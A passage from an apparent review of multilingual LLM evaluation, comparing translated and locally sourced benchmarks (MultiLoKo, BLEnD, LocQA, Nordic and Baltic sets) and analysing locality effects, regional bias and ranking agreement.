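A translated test leaves out most local knowledge, and scores on local questions written separately for each language are hard to compare. Some benchmark makers argue that one test can be both local and parallel. Hupkes and Bogoychev translated MultiLoKo's local questions, so a model can answer the same question about Sweden in Swedish and in English. Other researchers ask one question in every language and accept a different answer for each place, such as 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico for the emergency phone number.

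### Translating in both directions

Hupkes and Bogoychev had people translate the questions from MultiLoKo's 30 other languages into English, and its English questions into those 30 languages. For Swedish, this gives four combinations of topic and query language, shown here with invented scores for one model:

| Questions | Asked in Swedish | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Written in Swedish, on Swedish topics | 30 | 33 |
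| Written in English, on topics local to English speakers | 40 | 50 |

The mother tongue effect (MTE) is a model's score on local questions asked in the local language minus its score on the same questions in English. Here it is 30 − 33 = −3, so the model answers questions about Sweden slightly better in English than in Swedish.

The locality effect (LE) is the score on locally sourced questions minus the score on questions translated from English, with both sets in the same query language. Here it is 30 − 40 = −10. A developer who had only the translated set would overestimate by ten points how well the model answers Swedish questions about Sweden. In one passage of their paper, Hupkes and Bogoychev subtract in the opposite order, which would make this LE +10, but their list of definitions uses the order given here.

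MTE compares scores on the same facts, so it isn't affected if the Swedish topics are harder than the English ones, but LE is. An LE of −10 could mean that the model has learned less about Sweden than about the United States, or just that the Swedish writers asked harder questions.

Neither measure includes the score of 50, but it helps show that the model loses ten points on the English topics when the questions are in Swedish, and only three on the Swedish topics. A developer with just one row of the table couldn't see this difference.

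Poor translations usually make both MTE and LE too high, because each measure subtracts a score on translated questions from a score on original ones. Suppose translation errors lowered the model's score by three points on each translated set. With perfect translations, the model would have scored 36 on the Swedish topics in English and 43 on the English topics in Swedish, so MTE would be −6 instead of −3, and LE would be −13 instead of −10. Avoiding this bias is a good reason to pay for human translators. With human translations, Hupkes and Bogoychev found a positive MTE for most languages, while LE was positive in some and negative in others.

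This design is expensive. People wrote 15,500 questions for MultiLoKo and then produced 30,000 translations, twice as many as translating in one direction would have required. The translations only connect each language with English. A question about Korea exists in Korean and English but not in Swedish, and putting every question into every language would take 465,000 translations. ECLeKTic has all its questions in all its languages, but it is far smaller.

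Local terms can also be hard to translate. Suppose a Swede asks what people eat on *fettisdagen* (Shrove Tuesday). The answer is *semla*, a bun filled with cream. A British reader asked the same question in English will think of pancakes, so the translator has to add "in Sweden", which the Swedish version left the reader to infer. English also has no everyday word for a *semla*, so someone has to decide whether "cream bun" is a correct answer.

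### One question with many right answers

A benchmark maker could instead leave the question about Shrove Tuesday general, and accept *semla* for Sweden and pancakes for Britain. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) took this approach to everyday life in 16 countries and regions. Native annotators from each place wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The team removed questions that could apply to only one country and turned the rest into 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They then replaced "your country" with the name of each place. Native speakers translated the questions, so a model can answer the question about Greece in Greek or English. BLEnD covers 13 languages, including Hausa, Amharic and Sundanese.

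Few reference works list children's snacks, so five people from each place answered every question, giving up to three answers each. On average, 3.16 of the five people agreed on the most popular answer. A model is right if its answer matches any of theirs, which makes some places easier than others. For example, a model can match any of eight answers in a country where the five people name eight different snacks, but only one where they all name the same snack.

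The same template can also suit one place better than another. Annotators said "I don't know" about once per question on average, but 0.42 times in South Korea and 1.91 times in Northern Nigeria. They said it more often about sports and holidays, probably because some sports and holidays aren't common everywhere.

The models that Myung and colleagues tested on BLEnD in 2024 averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Both sets of questions covered the same topics, so the gap can't come from Ethiopian writers choosing different ones. It could still come from the models' poor Amharic, missing knowledge or the scoring. BLEnD checks answers against a list after reducing words to their basic forms, which works badly in some languages. When one research team had people regrade its system's Persian answers on a later version of BLEnD,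 the score rose by 18 points.

*XLQA* (Roh, Ju and Lee, 2025) took 3,000 English questions from older benchmarks and looked for those whose answer changes with the place. For example, "How long did it take the Twin Towers to be built?" refers to the World Trade Center for an American, but a Korean may think of the LG Twin Towers in Seoul. GPT-4.1 translated the questions into seven languages and searched the web for an answer suited to each language. If an answer differed from the English one, three speakers of the language checked it. A question counted as locale-sensitive if at least one language had a different answer, and as locale-invariant otherwise.

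By this count, 2,356 of the 3,000 questions were locale-sensitive, which is probably far too many. The examples include who coaches the Toronto Raptors and who played TJ in the American sitcom *Head of the Class*. The Raptors' coach doesn't depend on where the question is asked, so GPT-4.1 may have found web pages of different ages. A benchmark that accepts both answers would then count an outdated one as local knowledge.

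The locale-sensitive questions may be harder than the locale-invariant ones for reasons other than local knowledge, perhaps because many of them are about actors and athletes. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, averaged 42.7% exact match on the locale-invariant questions and 20.1% on the locale-sensitive ones. Roh and colleagues conclude that models lack local knowledge, but Gemma's score fell by almost as much in English, from 59.1% to 37.7%, although the English answers had not been adapted to another country.

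### A language is not a place

BLEnD's questions name the country, but people who ask a chatbot about the tax year or the voting age often don't. The model then has to guess the country, and the language narrows the options only a little. Spanish is official in about 20 countries, Arabic in more than 20, and people in mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore all write Chinese. A benchmark with one accepted answer per language, such as Spain's emergency number for Spanish, would penalise a model for giving a user in Mexico the Mexican number.

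*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a benchmark that tests which place models assume when a question doesn't mention one. It has 44 questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", in 12 languages. Annotators found the right answer to each question for 49 combinations of language and place, which makes 2,156 items. Twenty of the combinations are for Spanish, including Spanish in the United States. English and French have seven each, Chinese has only two (China and Singapore), and Arabic is not included.

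Mor-Lan and colleagues measured two kinds of bias in 32 models. One of them, global bias, is how often a model gives the American answer to questions in other languages, minus how often that answer is right. Many countries share an answer with the United States, so the American answer was right in 26% of cases. The models gave it in 50%, sometimes alongside other answers, for an average global bias of 0.24. Grok 4 had the highest global bias, at 0.42, and Falcon 3's was close to zero.

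Regional bias compares places that share a language. It divides a place's share of the matches in the model's answers by its share in the data. If Honduras accounts for 5% of the matches in the Spanish data but only 4% in the model's answers, its regional bias is 0.8. A value above 1 means the model favours the place. In Spanish, models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

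Places with more speakers generally did better, but the effect was modest. A tenfold increase in speakers raised a place's regional bias by about 0.19, and the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation between places. A person in Tegucigalpa is therefore more likely than one in Mexico City to get an answer that is correct for a different place.

The global bias figure makes models look worse than they are, because it includes the 17.5% of responses that gave the right local answer but added the American one. When asked in Korean for the international phone code, for instance, one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. This is a reasonable reply to an unclear question, even if a Korean user has no special interest in the American code. An American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5% of responses, as when a model answered a French question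 about "the constitution" with the date of the American constitution.

Listing more answers can raise global bias even when all of them are correct. A model that gave the right answer for all 20 Spanish-speaking places would always include the American answer, because the United States is one of the 20. This probably explains much of what Mor-Lan and colleagues call a "Cultural Alignment Tax". They compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to respond helpfully to requests. The tuned versions had a higher global bias but a lower regional bias, and they listed more answers per question. The more answers a model gained through tuning, the more its global bias rose (correlation 0.95).

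Some of the bias remained when the prompt named the place. Among models that then answered more than 70% of the questions correctly, the most accurate gave American answers in a larger share of their mistakes. *MAPLE* (2026) introduces another benchmark, LocalNewsQA, that is better suited to separating what a model knows from what it assumes. Some of its questions name the place. Others leave it to the context, and each of these comes with a second place where the right answer is different. If a model knows the top football league in both countries but gives the same one whichever country the context indicates, it is ignoring the place.

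Naming the country in a question makes clear which place it is about, but scores for places that share a language still differ widely. In BLEnD, GPT-4 scored almost 32 points higher on questions about South Korea than on questions about North Korea, with both sets asked in Korean. Among the wrong answers about North Korea that people reviewed, 18% contained words used only in South Korea.

Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and place, this time with several Arabic-speaking countries. These are GPT-4.1's scores on some of the new questions:

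| Place | Query language | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Arabic | 64.6 |
| Egypt | English | 58.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Arabic | 61.4 |
| Saudi Arabia | English | 54.4 |
| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2 |
| Morocco | English | 43.4 |
| Singapore | Tamil | 65.2 |
| Singapore | English | 85.2 |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6 |
| Sri Lanka | English | 47.4 |

An average Arabic score would hide that the model did half as well on Morocco as on Egypt. In English the gap shrinks from 33 points to 15, so missing knowledge about Morocco is probably not the only cause. For example, Moroccan annotators may have answered with dialect words that the model didn't use. The Tamil scores differ by 27 points between Singapore and Sri Lanka, so a developer serving Tamil speakers in Colombo would learn little from testing the model on questions from Tamil speakers in Singapore.

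Ousidhoum and colleagues based their main results only on the new questions because the original ones have been public since 2024. Some competitors had perfect scores on the original questions about China, which suggests that the models they used had been trained on those questions.

People in different places also use the same language differently. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,607 multiple-choice questions about Chinese expressions from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In one question, someone recalls always ordering a cup of "kick ball" in coffee shops as a child. In Singapore and Malaysia this can mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink, but one of the wrong replies scolds the speaker for playing football in a coffee shop.

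The 11 models tested on RegioZH averaged 60.9% on the questions from Taiwan and 31.5% on those from Singapore. Annotators wrote the questions separately for each place, so the Singaporean ones could have been harder. But people scored 79.5% on them and 83.4% on the Taiwanese ones, a much smaller difference. RegioZH mainly tests the meaning of words, and its questions aren't parallel. Still, it shows that a model can read standard Chinese well and misunderstand a Singaporean's question, whether or not it knows the local facts needed to answer it.

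### The limits of shared questions

A question asked in every country has to be about something every country has. Myung and colleagues removed questions with names from a single country, and Mor-Lan and colleagues chose questions that were easy to translate. Researchers can ask about the retirement age or a common snack in any country, but not about how often mourners strike the gong at a Murut funeral. Questions like the one about the gong may be the best test of whether a model has learned from local sources.

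Shared questions can also be ones that hardly anyone would ask. LocQA, for example, includes questions about whether a flock of storks and a herd of elephants share a collective noun and about the shortest national highway. Such questions can still reveal which country a model assumes, but a good score on them doesn't show that the model is useful.

Even sensible questions can become unnatural in translation. Mor-Lan and colleagues told their translators to use the general Hebrew word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", the name of Israel's, because "Knesset" would give away the country. An Israeli user would probably write "Knesset" and get an answer about Israel. LocQA may therefore overstate how often models pick the wrong country in real conversations, where users naturally give such clues.

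Checks on translation quality can also remove local content. For XLQA, GPT-4.1 translated each question back into English, and the researchers dropped any question whose meaning had changed in any language. They discarded 10.8% of the translated material, mostly because of mistranslated cultural terms or ambiguous wording that the translation had reinterpreted. The filter improved the translations, but the questions most closely tied to one culture were probably the most likely to fail it.

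Each shared question also needs an answer for every place. BLEnD's multiple-choice questions were available only in English at first, because the wrong options came from other countries' answers and Myung and colleagues would have had to translate them all. Adding one question to LocQA means finding 49 answers, then regularly checking and updating them, since governments change retirement ages and parental leave.

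## Would a translated test lead to the same conclusions?

Developers use multilingual scores mainly to choose a model and to decide which language to improve. A company that wants a chatbot for Swedish users has to pick one of several models. A developer with a budget for more training text has to decide whether to spend it on Swedish, Khmer or Urdu. MultiLoKo's results suggest that a translated test could be good enough for the company and still mislead the developer.

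### Ranking models and ranking languages

Hupkes and Bogoychev measured the locality effect (LE), the local score minus the translated score, for 11 models from 2024. They used a set of 250 local questions and a set of 250 translated ones in each of 30 languages. The models came out in the same order on both sets, and no model's average LE was larger than 3.3 points in either direction. The effect in single languages was much larger, as the results for the three best models show:

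| Model | Average LE | Lowest LE in a language | Highest LE in a language | Agreement on the order of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | −21 | +15 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | −13 | +17 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | −22 | +14 | 0.64 |

The averages are close to zero because gains in some languages cancel out losses in others. GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on the local questions than on the translated ones in one language, and 14 points higher in another. These are large differences for a model that averaged 34% on the local questions. Some of the variation between languages is luck in the choice of questions. With 250 questions in each set and scores of around a third, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about eight points, so luck can't explain a difference of 22.

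The last column shows how closely the order of the languages, from the model's best to its worst, matches between the two sets. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across all 11 models, the value ranged from 0.45 for Qwen2.5 72B to 0.88 for the chat version of Mixtral 8x22B. A developer who used the translated test to find a model's weakest languages would often have chosen different ones with the local test. This doesn't show which choice is better, because the local questions may be harder in some languages than in others.

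The stable order of the models is only weak evidence that a translated test would lead to the same conclusions. As in the comparison of human and machine translation, the models' average scores were spread so widely that almost any test would put them in roughly the same order. The top three were within half a point of each other, so it was partly luck that their order stayed the same. The order is also based on averages over all the languages, while the company in Sweden needs the best model in Swedish. Suppose one model loses ten points in Swedish when local questions replace translated ones, and its rival loses two. The company could then choose the wrong model by relying on the translated test, even if both models' averages over 30 languages hardly changed.

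### Seven comparisons in Nordic and Baltic languages

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues ranked models separately in each language to measure proxy validity, the extent to which a translated test can replace a local one and lead to the same conclusions. They tested 29 open-weight models on seven local question sets in five languages, and on MMLU questions translated into the same languages with DeepL. The translated test had about 2,800 questions per language, all with culture labels from Global-MMLU.

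The local sets differ greatly. Skolprov combines the Swedish university entrance exam with licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists. Exam-ET, from *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025), contains questions from two decades of Estonian school exams. The Danish set consists of official tests for citizenship and residence permits. NRK-Quiz draws on quizzes from Norway's public broadcaster. An example question in *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian* (2025) is what the northern Norwegian word *læsta* means (woollen socks). INCLUDE provides the Lithuanian set and a second Estonian one.

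The seventh set, SwedishFacts, comes from *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025). Two student assistants wrote most of its questions about the hosts of *Sommar i P1*, a radio programme in which a different public figure talks about their life and plays music in each episode. The rest are about sports events. One question is which brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides at Vätternrundan, a long-distance cycling event (answer: Husqvarna). SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven sets without answer options.

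| Local set | Language | Questions | Culturally sensitive | Ranking agreement with translated MMLU | Top five in common | Top three in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish | 545 | 14% | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Exam-ET | Estonian | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 534 | 69% | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| Danish citizenship tests | Danish | 668 | 95% | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
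| INCLUDE | Estonian | 224 | 17% | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 | 3 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 labelled the questions as culturally sensitive or agnostic. On a sample of 500, its labels matched the majority vote of three native speakers 91% of the time. Most of the errors were agnostic questions labelled as sensitive, so the percentages may be slightly too high.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, based on whether both tests put the same model ahead in each pair. Twenty-nine models make 406 pairs. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.89 means that the two tests agree on about 384 pairs and disagree on 22. At 0.51, they disagree on about 100.

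Thellmann and colleagues emphasise that the same five models scored highest on the translated test as on Skolprov, Exam-ET and the Lithuanian set. The top three, which they report only in an appendix, overlapped much less. The translated test's top three shared only one model with Skolprov's and only one with the Lithuanian set's, the minimum possible when both lists come from the same five models. The best models may have had such similar scores that their order was mostly chance. Either way, a company could have used the translated test to cut 29 models down to five, but should then have used something else to choose among them.

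### Why agreement between rankings proves little

Two tests can rank the 29 models similarly without having much else in common, because the models differ so much in size. They range from 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters, and a model at the top of that range will beat one at the bottom on almost any test. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet know more words because they are older, but foot size doesn't predict vocabulary within one class.

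To take this into account, Thellmann and colleagues predicted each model's local score in two ways. The first equation uses only the model's size and its ability to read the language:

y = β₀ + β₁s + β₂b

Here y is the score on the local set, and s is the logarithm of the number of parameters. The reading score b comes from Belebele, which has the same passages and multiple-choice questions in 122 language variants. The second equation adds x, the model's score on translated MMLU in the same language:

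y = β₀ + β₁s + β₂b + β₃x

If the second equation predicts the local scores clearly better than the first, the translated test contains information that size and reading ability don't. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the models' local scores that an equation explains. On Skolprov, R² rises from 0.856 to 0.984 when the equation includes the translated score.

The gain can only be small when the first equation already fits well, so the table below also shows the share of the remaining variance that the translated score explains. On Skolprov, size and reading leave 0.144 of the variance unexplained, and the gain of 0.128 is 89% of that. The other percentages are the squares of the partial correlations that Thellmann and colleagues report.

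| Local set | R² without translated score | R² with it | Share of the remainder explained | β₃ (95% interval) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.984 | 89% | 1.06 (0.80 to 1.19) | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.890 | 0.965 | 69% | 0.94 (0.67 to 1.13) | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.975 | 62% | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.59) | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.979 | 53% | 0.52 (0.34 to 0.85) | Robust |
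| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.818 | 0.877 | 32% | 0.84 (−0.02 to 1.30) | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.951 | 0.960 | 18% | 0.31 (0.01 to 0.57) | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.388 | 5% | 0.14 (−0.10 to 0.33) | Null |

The coefficient β₃ is the expected difference in local score between two models that have the same size and reading ability but score one point apart on translated MMLU. It is about one point for Skolprov and a seventh of a point for SwedishFacts.

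Adding even a useless predictor raises R² a little, so Thellmann and colleagues used an F-test to check whether the gain was larger than expected by chance. F is the gain divided by (1 − R²) / 25, where R² is from the second equation and 25 is the number of models minus the four coefficients. For Skolprov, F is 0.128 / (0.016 / 25) = 200, which a useless predictor would practically never reach. For SwedishFacts, F is 0.035 / (0.612 / 25), or about 1.4, which a useless predictor would reach 24% of the time.

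Twenty-nine models are few for this kind of analysis, so a "robust" result also had to pass two further checks. The researchers redrew the sample of models 5,000 times, and the 95% interval for β₃ had to exclude zero. They also left out each of the 17 model families in turn, and the result had to remain significant every time. Two sets passed the F-test but failed at least one of these checks. The Danish result was no longer significant when any one of the Llama, Qwen or Cohere families was left out, and the result for the Estonian part of INCLUDE depended on the Qwen models. SwedishFacts failed the F-test and both checks.

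A translated test can have a weak result here without misleading anyone. Model size and Danish reading ability alone explain 95% of the differences on the citizenship tests, so MMLU can add little. A company that used translated MMLU to choose a model for Denmark would still have ranked the models roughly correctly. It could have got nearly the same ranking from the reading test and parameter counts, although developers of commercial models usually keep parameter counts secret.

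The first equation also fits the Estonian school exam scores very well, which may be partly due to the exams' content. Lillepalu and Alumäe included 484 questions from exams in Estonian as a second language, mostly gap-filling and reading comprehension. Belebele scores should predict scores on those questions well, regardless of what the model knows about Estonia.

Another possible explanation for the robust results is that a model may do well on translated MMLU because it knows MMLU's subject matter, or even its questions, from English. Thellmann and colleagues therefore added the English MMLU score as a third control. The translated score still improved the prediction significantly for the six multiple-choice sets. For SwedishFacts, the F-test remained non-significant (p = 0.092), but the interval for β₃ now excluded zero (0.06 to 0.48). "Null" therefore means that the study didn't find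 a reliable link, though a modest one may well exist.

### Local content or open answers?

A test about American law and chemistry may be a poor guide to what a model knows about Swedish radio hosts, but the SwedishFacts result can't establish this. SwedishFacts has the highest share of culturally sensitive questions, and it is the only set on which models have to write the answer themselves. Either difference could have weakened the link between the scores, and the study can't separate them.

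Scores on open questions depend partly on how much a model writes, which has nothing to do with Sweden and which translated MMLU can't predict. Kunz scored models by how many of the words in the reference answer appeared in their response, which favours longer responses. Llama 3 8B got full credit for correctly describing Sven-Göran Eriksson as a football coach, although it then listed several teams he never managed. By exact match, every model scored almost zero in Swedish, presumably because they answered in sentences.

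Also, none of Kunz's nine models got more than about a quarter of the questions right, and the smallest got 2%. When most answers are wrong, models are harder to tell apart, and any other test will predict their order less well.

There is also evidence that the content matters. In Kunz's tests, EuroLLM 9B, which was built for European languages, scored 23.1%, close to the 25.0% of Gemma 3 27B, which is three times its size. Further training on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text raised Llama 3 8B from 19.9% to 23.1%. On MSQA's 84 French questions, Chen and colleagues found that CroissantLLM, a small model made for French, got 11 right, while a general multilingual model of the same size got three. Models trained on more local text seem to answer more local questions correctly than expected for their size. A translated test is most likely to underrate such models, though neither study reports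 their scores on one.

Thellmann and colleagues also lean towards content as the explanation. They report that translated MMLU predicts a local set better when the two overlap more in content. SwedishFacts lies close to a line they drew through the six multiple-choice sets, as expected if local content alone explained its result. But this is weak evidence, because the line is based on only six points and wasn't statistically significant.

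The share of culturally sensitive questions doesn't explain the results by itself. Translated MMLU predicted model rankings well on both NRK-Quiz, where 86% of the questions are culturally sensitive, and the Lithuanian set, where 69% are. On NRK-Quiz, the rankings from the two tests agreed slightly more when only culturally sensitive questions were compared (0.88) than when only culturally agnostic ones were (0.82). Only 17% of the questions in the Estonian part of INCLUDE are sensitive, yet translated MMLU predicted its rankings much less well, possibly because 224 questions are too few to rank 29 models reliably.

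Overlap in content is a more plausible explanation, but the study has no good measure of it. The researchers matched the local subjects to MMLU's where they could, and found an approximate match for 85% of Skolprov and all of the Danish tests. Yet the translated score added very little on the Danish tests. They attribute this to the Danish questions having no real counterpart in MMLU, even though their subject, politics and society, does. That is probably true, but questions about northern Norwegian words for socks have no real counterpart in MMLU either. Having people rate the overlap question by question before seeing any results would be more convincing.

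Using only the culturally sensitive questions in a translated test doesn't bring it closer to measuring local knowledge either. Models ranked almost the same on MMLU's sensitive questions as on its agnostic ones, with agreement between 0.91 and 0.94 in every language. Agreement between MMLU's sensitive questions and those in SwedishFacts was only 0.52. This would make sense if MMLU's sensitive questions are mostly about the United States.

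In an appendix, Thellmann and colleagues ranked the models separately on the agnostic and the sensitive local questions in each language. In Swedish, nearly all the agnostic questions came from Skolprov and nearly all the sensitive ones from SwedishFacts, so this was almost a comparison of the two Swedish sets. The two rankings agreed at only 0.63. Skolprov, which consists mostly of medical licensing questions, agreed far better with a translated American test than with SwedishFacts, which was also written in Swedish. Whether two tests lead to the same choice of model seems to depend more on their subjects and format than on whether they were translated.

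### MSQA's different ranking

Chen and colleagues present a more dramatic reordering as evidence that existing tests miss cultural knowledge. They compared MSQA's ranking with those of SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA, using the models that appear in all three:

| Model | Rank on SimpleQA | Rank on Chinese SimpleQA | Rank on MSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus (thinking) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro (medium) | not stated | 3 | 7 |
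| GPT-5.2 (high) | 7 | not stated | 3 |

None of these is a translated test. SimpleQA is in English and covers different subject matter, so the comparison with it can't show how models would score on SimpleQA's questions in Thai or Korean. It does show that a good score on an English test is a poor reason to choose a model for questions about other cultures.

Doubao fell for the simpler reason that it does well in Chinese and less well in other languages, so a Chinese test ranks it higher. On MSQA's Chinese questions alone, the same version of Doubao came fifth of 21 models, but over all 11 languages it came eleventh.

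That doesn't work for Qwen. Qwen3.5-Plus came only fifteenth on MSQA's Chinese questions, so its results on two locally sourced Chinese tests differ sharply. MSQA's questions are about culture, and it chose them partly because they were difficult for other models, while Chinese SimpleQA covers general facts. Qwen's developers may also have focused more on questions like those in SimpleQA, which had been public for longer.

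Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. In MSQA's main results, GPT-5.2 has an F-score of 45.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus has 40.4. The five-point gap is enough to call GPT-5.2 better, but five other models lie between them, and four of those are less than two points ahead of Qwen3.5-Plus. A slightly different set of questions could have moved Qwen3.5-Plus up or down by several places.

### Which tests agree with users

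So far, the local set has served as the standard, and the question was whether a translated test matches it. One could also compare both kinds of test with what users prefer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, did this for 30 models and five languages. Their standard was Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They compared the models' ranking by votes with their ranking on each benchmark. For Chinese, they also included CMMLU, which consists of Chinese exam questions:

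| Test in Chinese | Subject | Source of the questions | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | School mathematics | Translated | 0.855 |
| ARC | School science | Translated | 0.818 |
| CMMLU | Chinese exams | Local | 0.682 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | Translated | 0.547 |
| Global-MMLU | MMLU's subjects | Translated | 0.487 |
| MMLU | MMLU's subjects | Translated | 0.473 |
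| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Translated | 0.233 |
| XQuAD | Reading comprehension | Translated | 0.110 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that local benchmarks are crucial, because CMMLU matched the votes much better than either translation of MMLU. This is the fairest comparison in the table because the three tests have a similar format, but it covers only one local benchmark in one language. With 30 models, the margins of error also overlap, from about 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU's correlation and from about 0.14 to 0.71 for translated MMLU's.

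Two translated tests also did better than CMMLU. ARC consists of American school science questions, yet its Chinese translation predicted users' votes better than real Chinese exams did. In the other four languages, its correlation with the votes was between 0.74 and 0.80. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, objects that such questions are as unsuitable for testing a model's Icelandic as they would be for testing Icelandic pupils. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model knows about Iceland, but less so if the aim is to predict users' votes.

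Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning doesn't depend on language and survives translation well. The models' general strength probably also plays a part, as it did in the Nordic and Baltic comparisons, because models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at other things people want. High demand for mathematics can't explain why mathematics scores match the votes, since only 3% to 7% of the requests Wu and colleagues examined were about mathematics, while 30% to 45% were writing tasks.

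The votes are a questionable standard for local knowledge. A vote on a birthday poem doesn't show whether the model knows the voting age, and a voter who asks a factual question may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. Agreement with the votes shows that a test identifies models people like. Someone who needs correct answers about Chinese tax law would still do better to test models on that subject.

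The size of CMMLU's advantage is also uncertain. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite a study by Son and others in which KMMLU, the Korean exam set, had a correlation of 0.94 with a human ranking of models, compared with 0.86 for a translated MMLU. The local test was ahead again, but by 0.08 instead of about 0.2. A translated test with a correlation of 0.86 would be good enough for many purposes, unlike one with 0.47.

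### What would settle it

The easiest useful experiment would be to write three plausible wrong options for each of Kunz's existing questions and run the same models again. This would separate the effect of local content from that of open answers. If translated MMLU then predicted the scores well, the open format was the main reason it had predicted the original scores badly. If the predictions were still bad, the main reason was the Swedish content. Researchers could also translate SimpleQA into Swedish, since its questions are open but have little to do with Sweden. If translated MMLU predicted those scores badly too, that would again point to the format.

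A second experiment would repeat the comparison with professional translations and with those of a current language model. Thellmann and colleagues used only DeepL, and a weak relationship between scores on two tests could come from bad translation as easily as from foreign content. The experiment would show how much the relationship strengthens when the translation improves. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* describes an Icelandic version of HellaSwag so poor that any native speaker would notice immediately. A test like that could rank models badly even if its subject matter suited Iceland.

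The languages also need to be further from English. Swedish, Danish and Norwegian are closely related to English. Estonian and Lithuanian are not, but both use the Latin alphabet, and their speakers live in rich European countries with plenty of text online. Translation is likely to be worse in Khmer or Yoruba, and less local knowledge will be online. Both would probably weaken the link, so the Nordic and Baltic results may be close to the best that a translated test can do.

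The choice of models matters just as much. Buyers rarely have to choose between a model with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 123 billion, so a more useful study would check whether ten leading commercial models with nearly equal scores on translated MMLU also score nearly the same on local questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 on MSQA suggests that they might not.

A developer couldn't use these experiments to decide which language to improve, because each compares models within a single language. MultiLoKo shows that this choice depends on whether the questions are local or translated, but not which kind of question to trust. To find that out, researchers would have to know how hard the local questions are in each language, and whether a model that fails them lacks the facts or struggles with the language.

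## Missing knowledge or weak language ability?

A model may do badly on Swahili questions about Tanzania because it never learned the facts, or because it learned them but understands Swahili poorly. A developer can't tell which from the Swahili score alone. A model that lacks the facts needs more text about Tanzania, while one that understands Swahili poorly needs more Swahili text, on almost any subject.

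One way to find out is to ask the same question in English, which most models handle best. A correct answer in English shows that the model has learned the fact, unless it guessed. If the model is wrong in both languages, it may not have learned the fact, or it may have learned it from Swahili text and be unable to recall it in English.

### The same local questions in English

MultiLoKo allows this test because people translated its local questions into English, whereas INCLUDE's comparison of prompt languages changed only the instructions. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that the best models did better in the original language. The average mother tongue effect (MTE), the score in the local language minus the score in English, was 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 6.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Gemini scored about 34% in the original languages, so it gave nearly a fifth fewer correct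 answers in English.

If weak language ability were the main problem, asking the questions in English should have raised the scores. It did for Mixtral 8x22B, whose average MTE was −2.2, and for that model's chat version, at −5.4. The effect also varied between languages, from −10 to +16 for Gemini. Where the average over all models was negative or close to zero, the models had nearly always done very badly in the local language, so switching to English could not lower their scores much. Hindi was the exception, because models did reasonably well in Hindi and still improved in English.

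An average can hide how often a model knows an answer in one language only. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore took all the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, and measured how many it answered correctly in both. The best models, Gemini and Llama 3.1 405B, managed 46%. For Gemini, that works out roughly as follows for every 100 local questions:

| Result | Questions |
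|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 20 |
| Right only in the local language | 14 |
| Right only in English | 8 |
| Wrong in both | 58 |

Gemini got 66 of these questions wrong in the local language but answered eight of them correctly in English. So the fact was probably not missing in about one failure in eight, but the test can't show what caused the other 58.

Even the eight are uncertain. As with ECLeKTic's transfer score, a model that is unsure of its facts can be right in only one language by luck. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly in each language, independently, it would be right in both languages on only a third of the questions it got right in at least one. Exact-match scoring can also accept a name in English but reject a Bengali spelling of it that isn't in the answer key.

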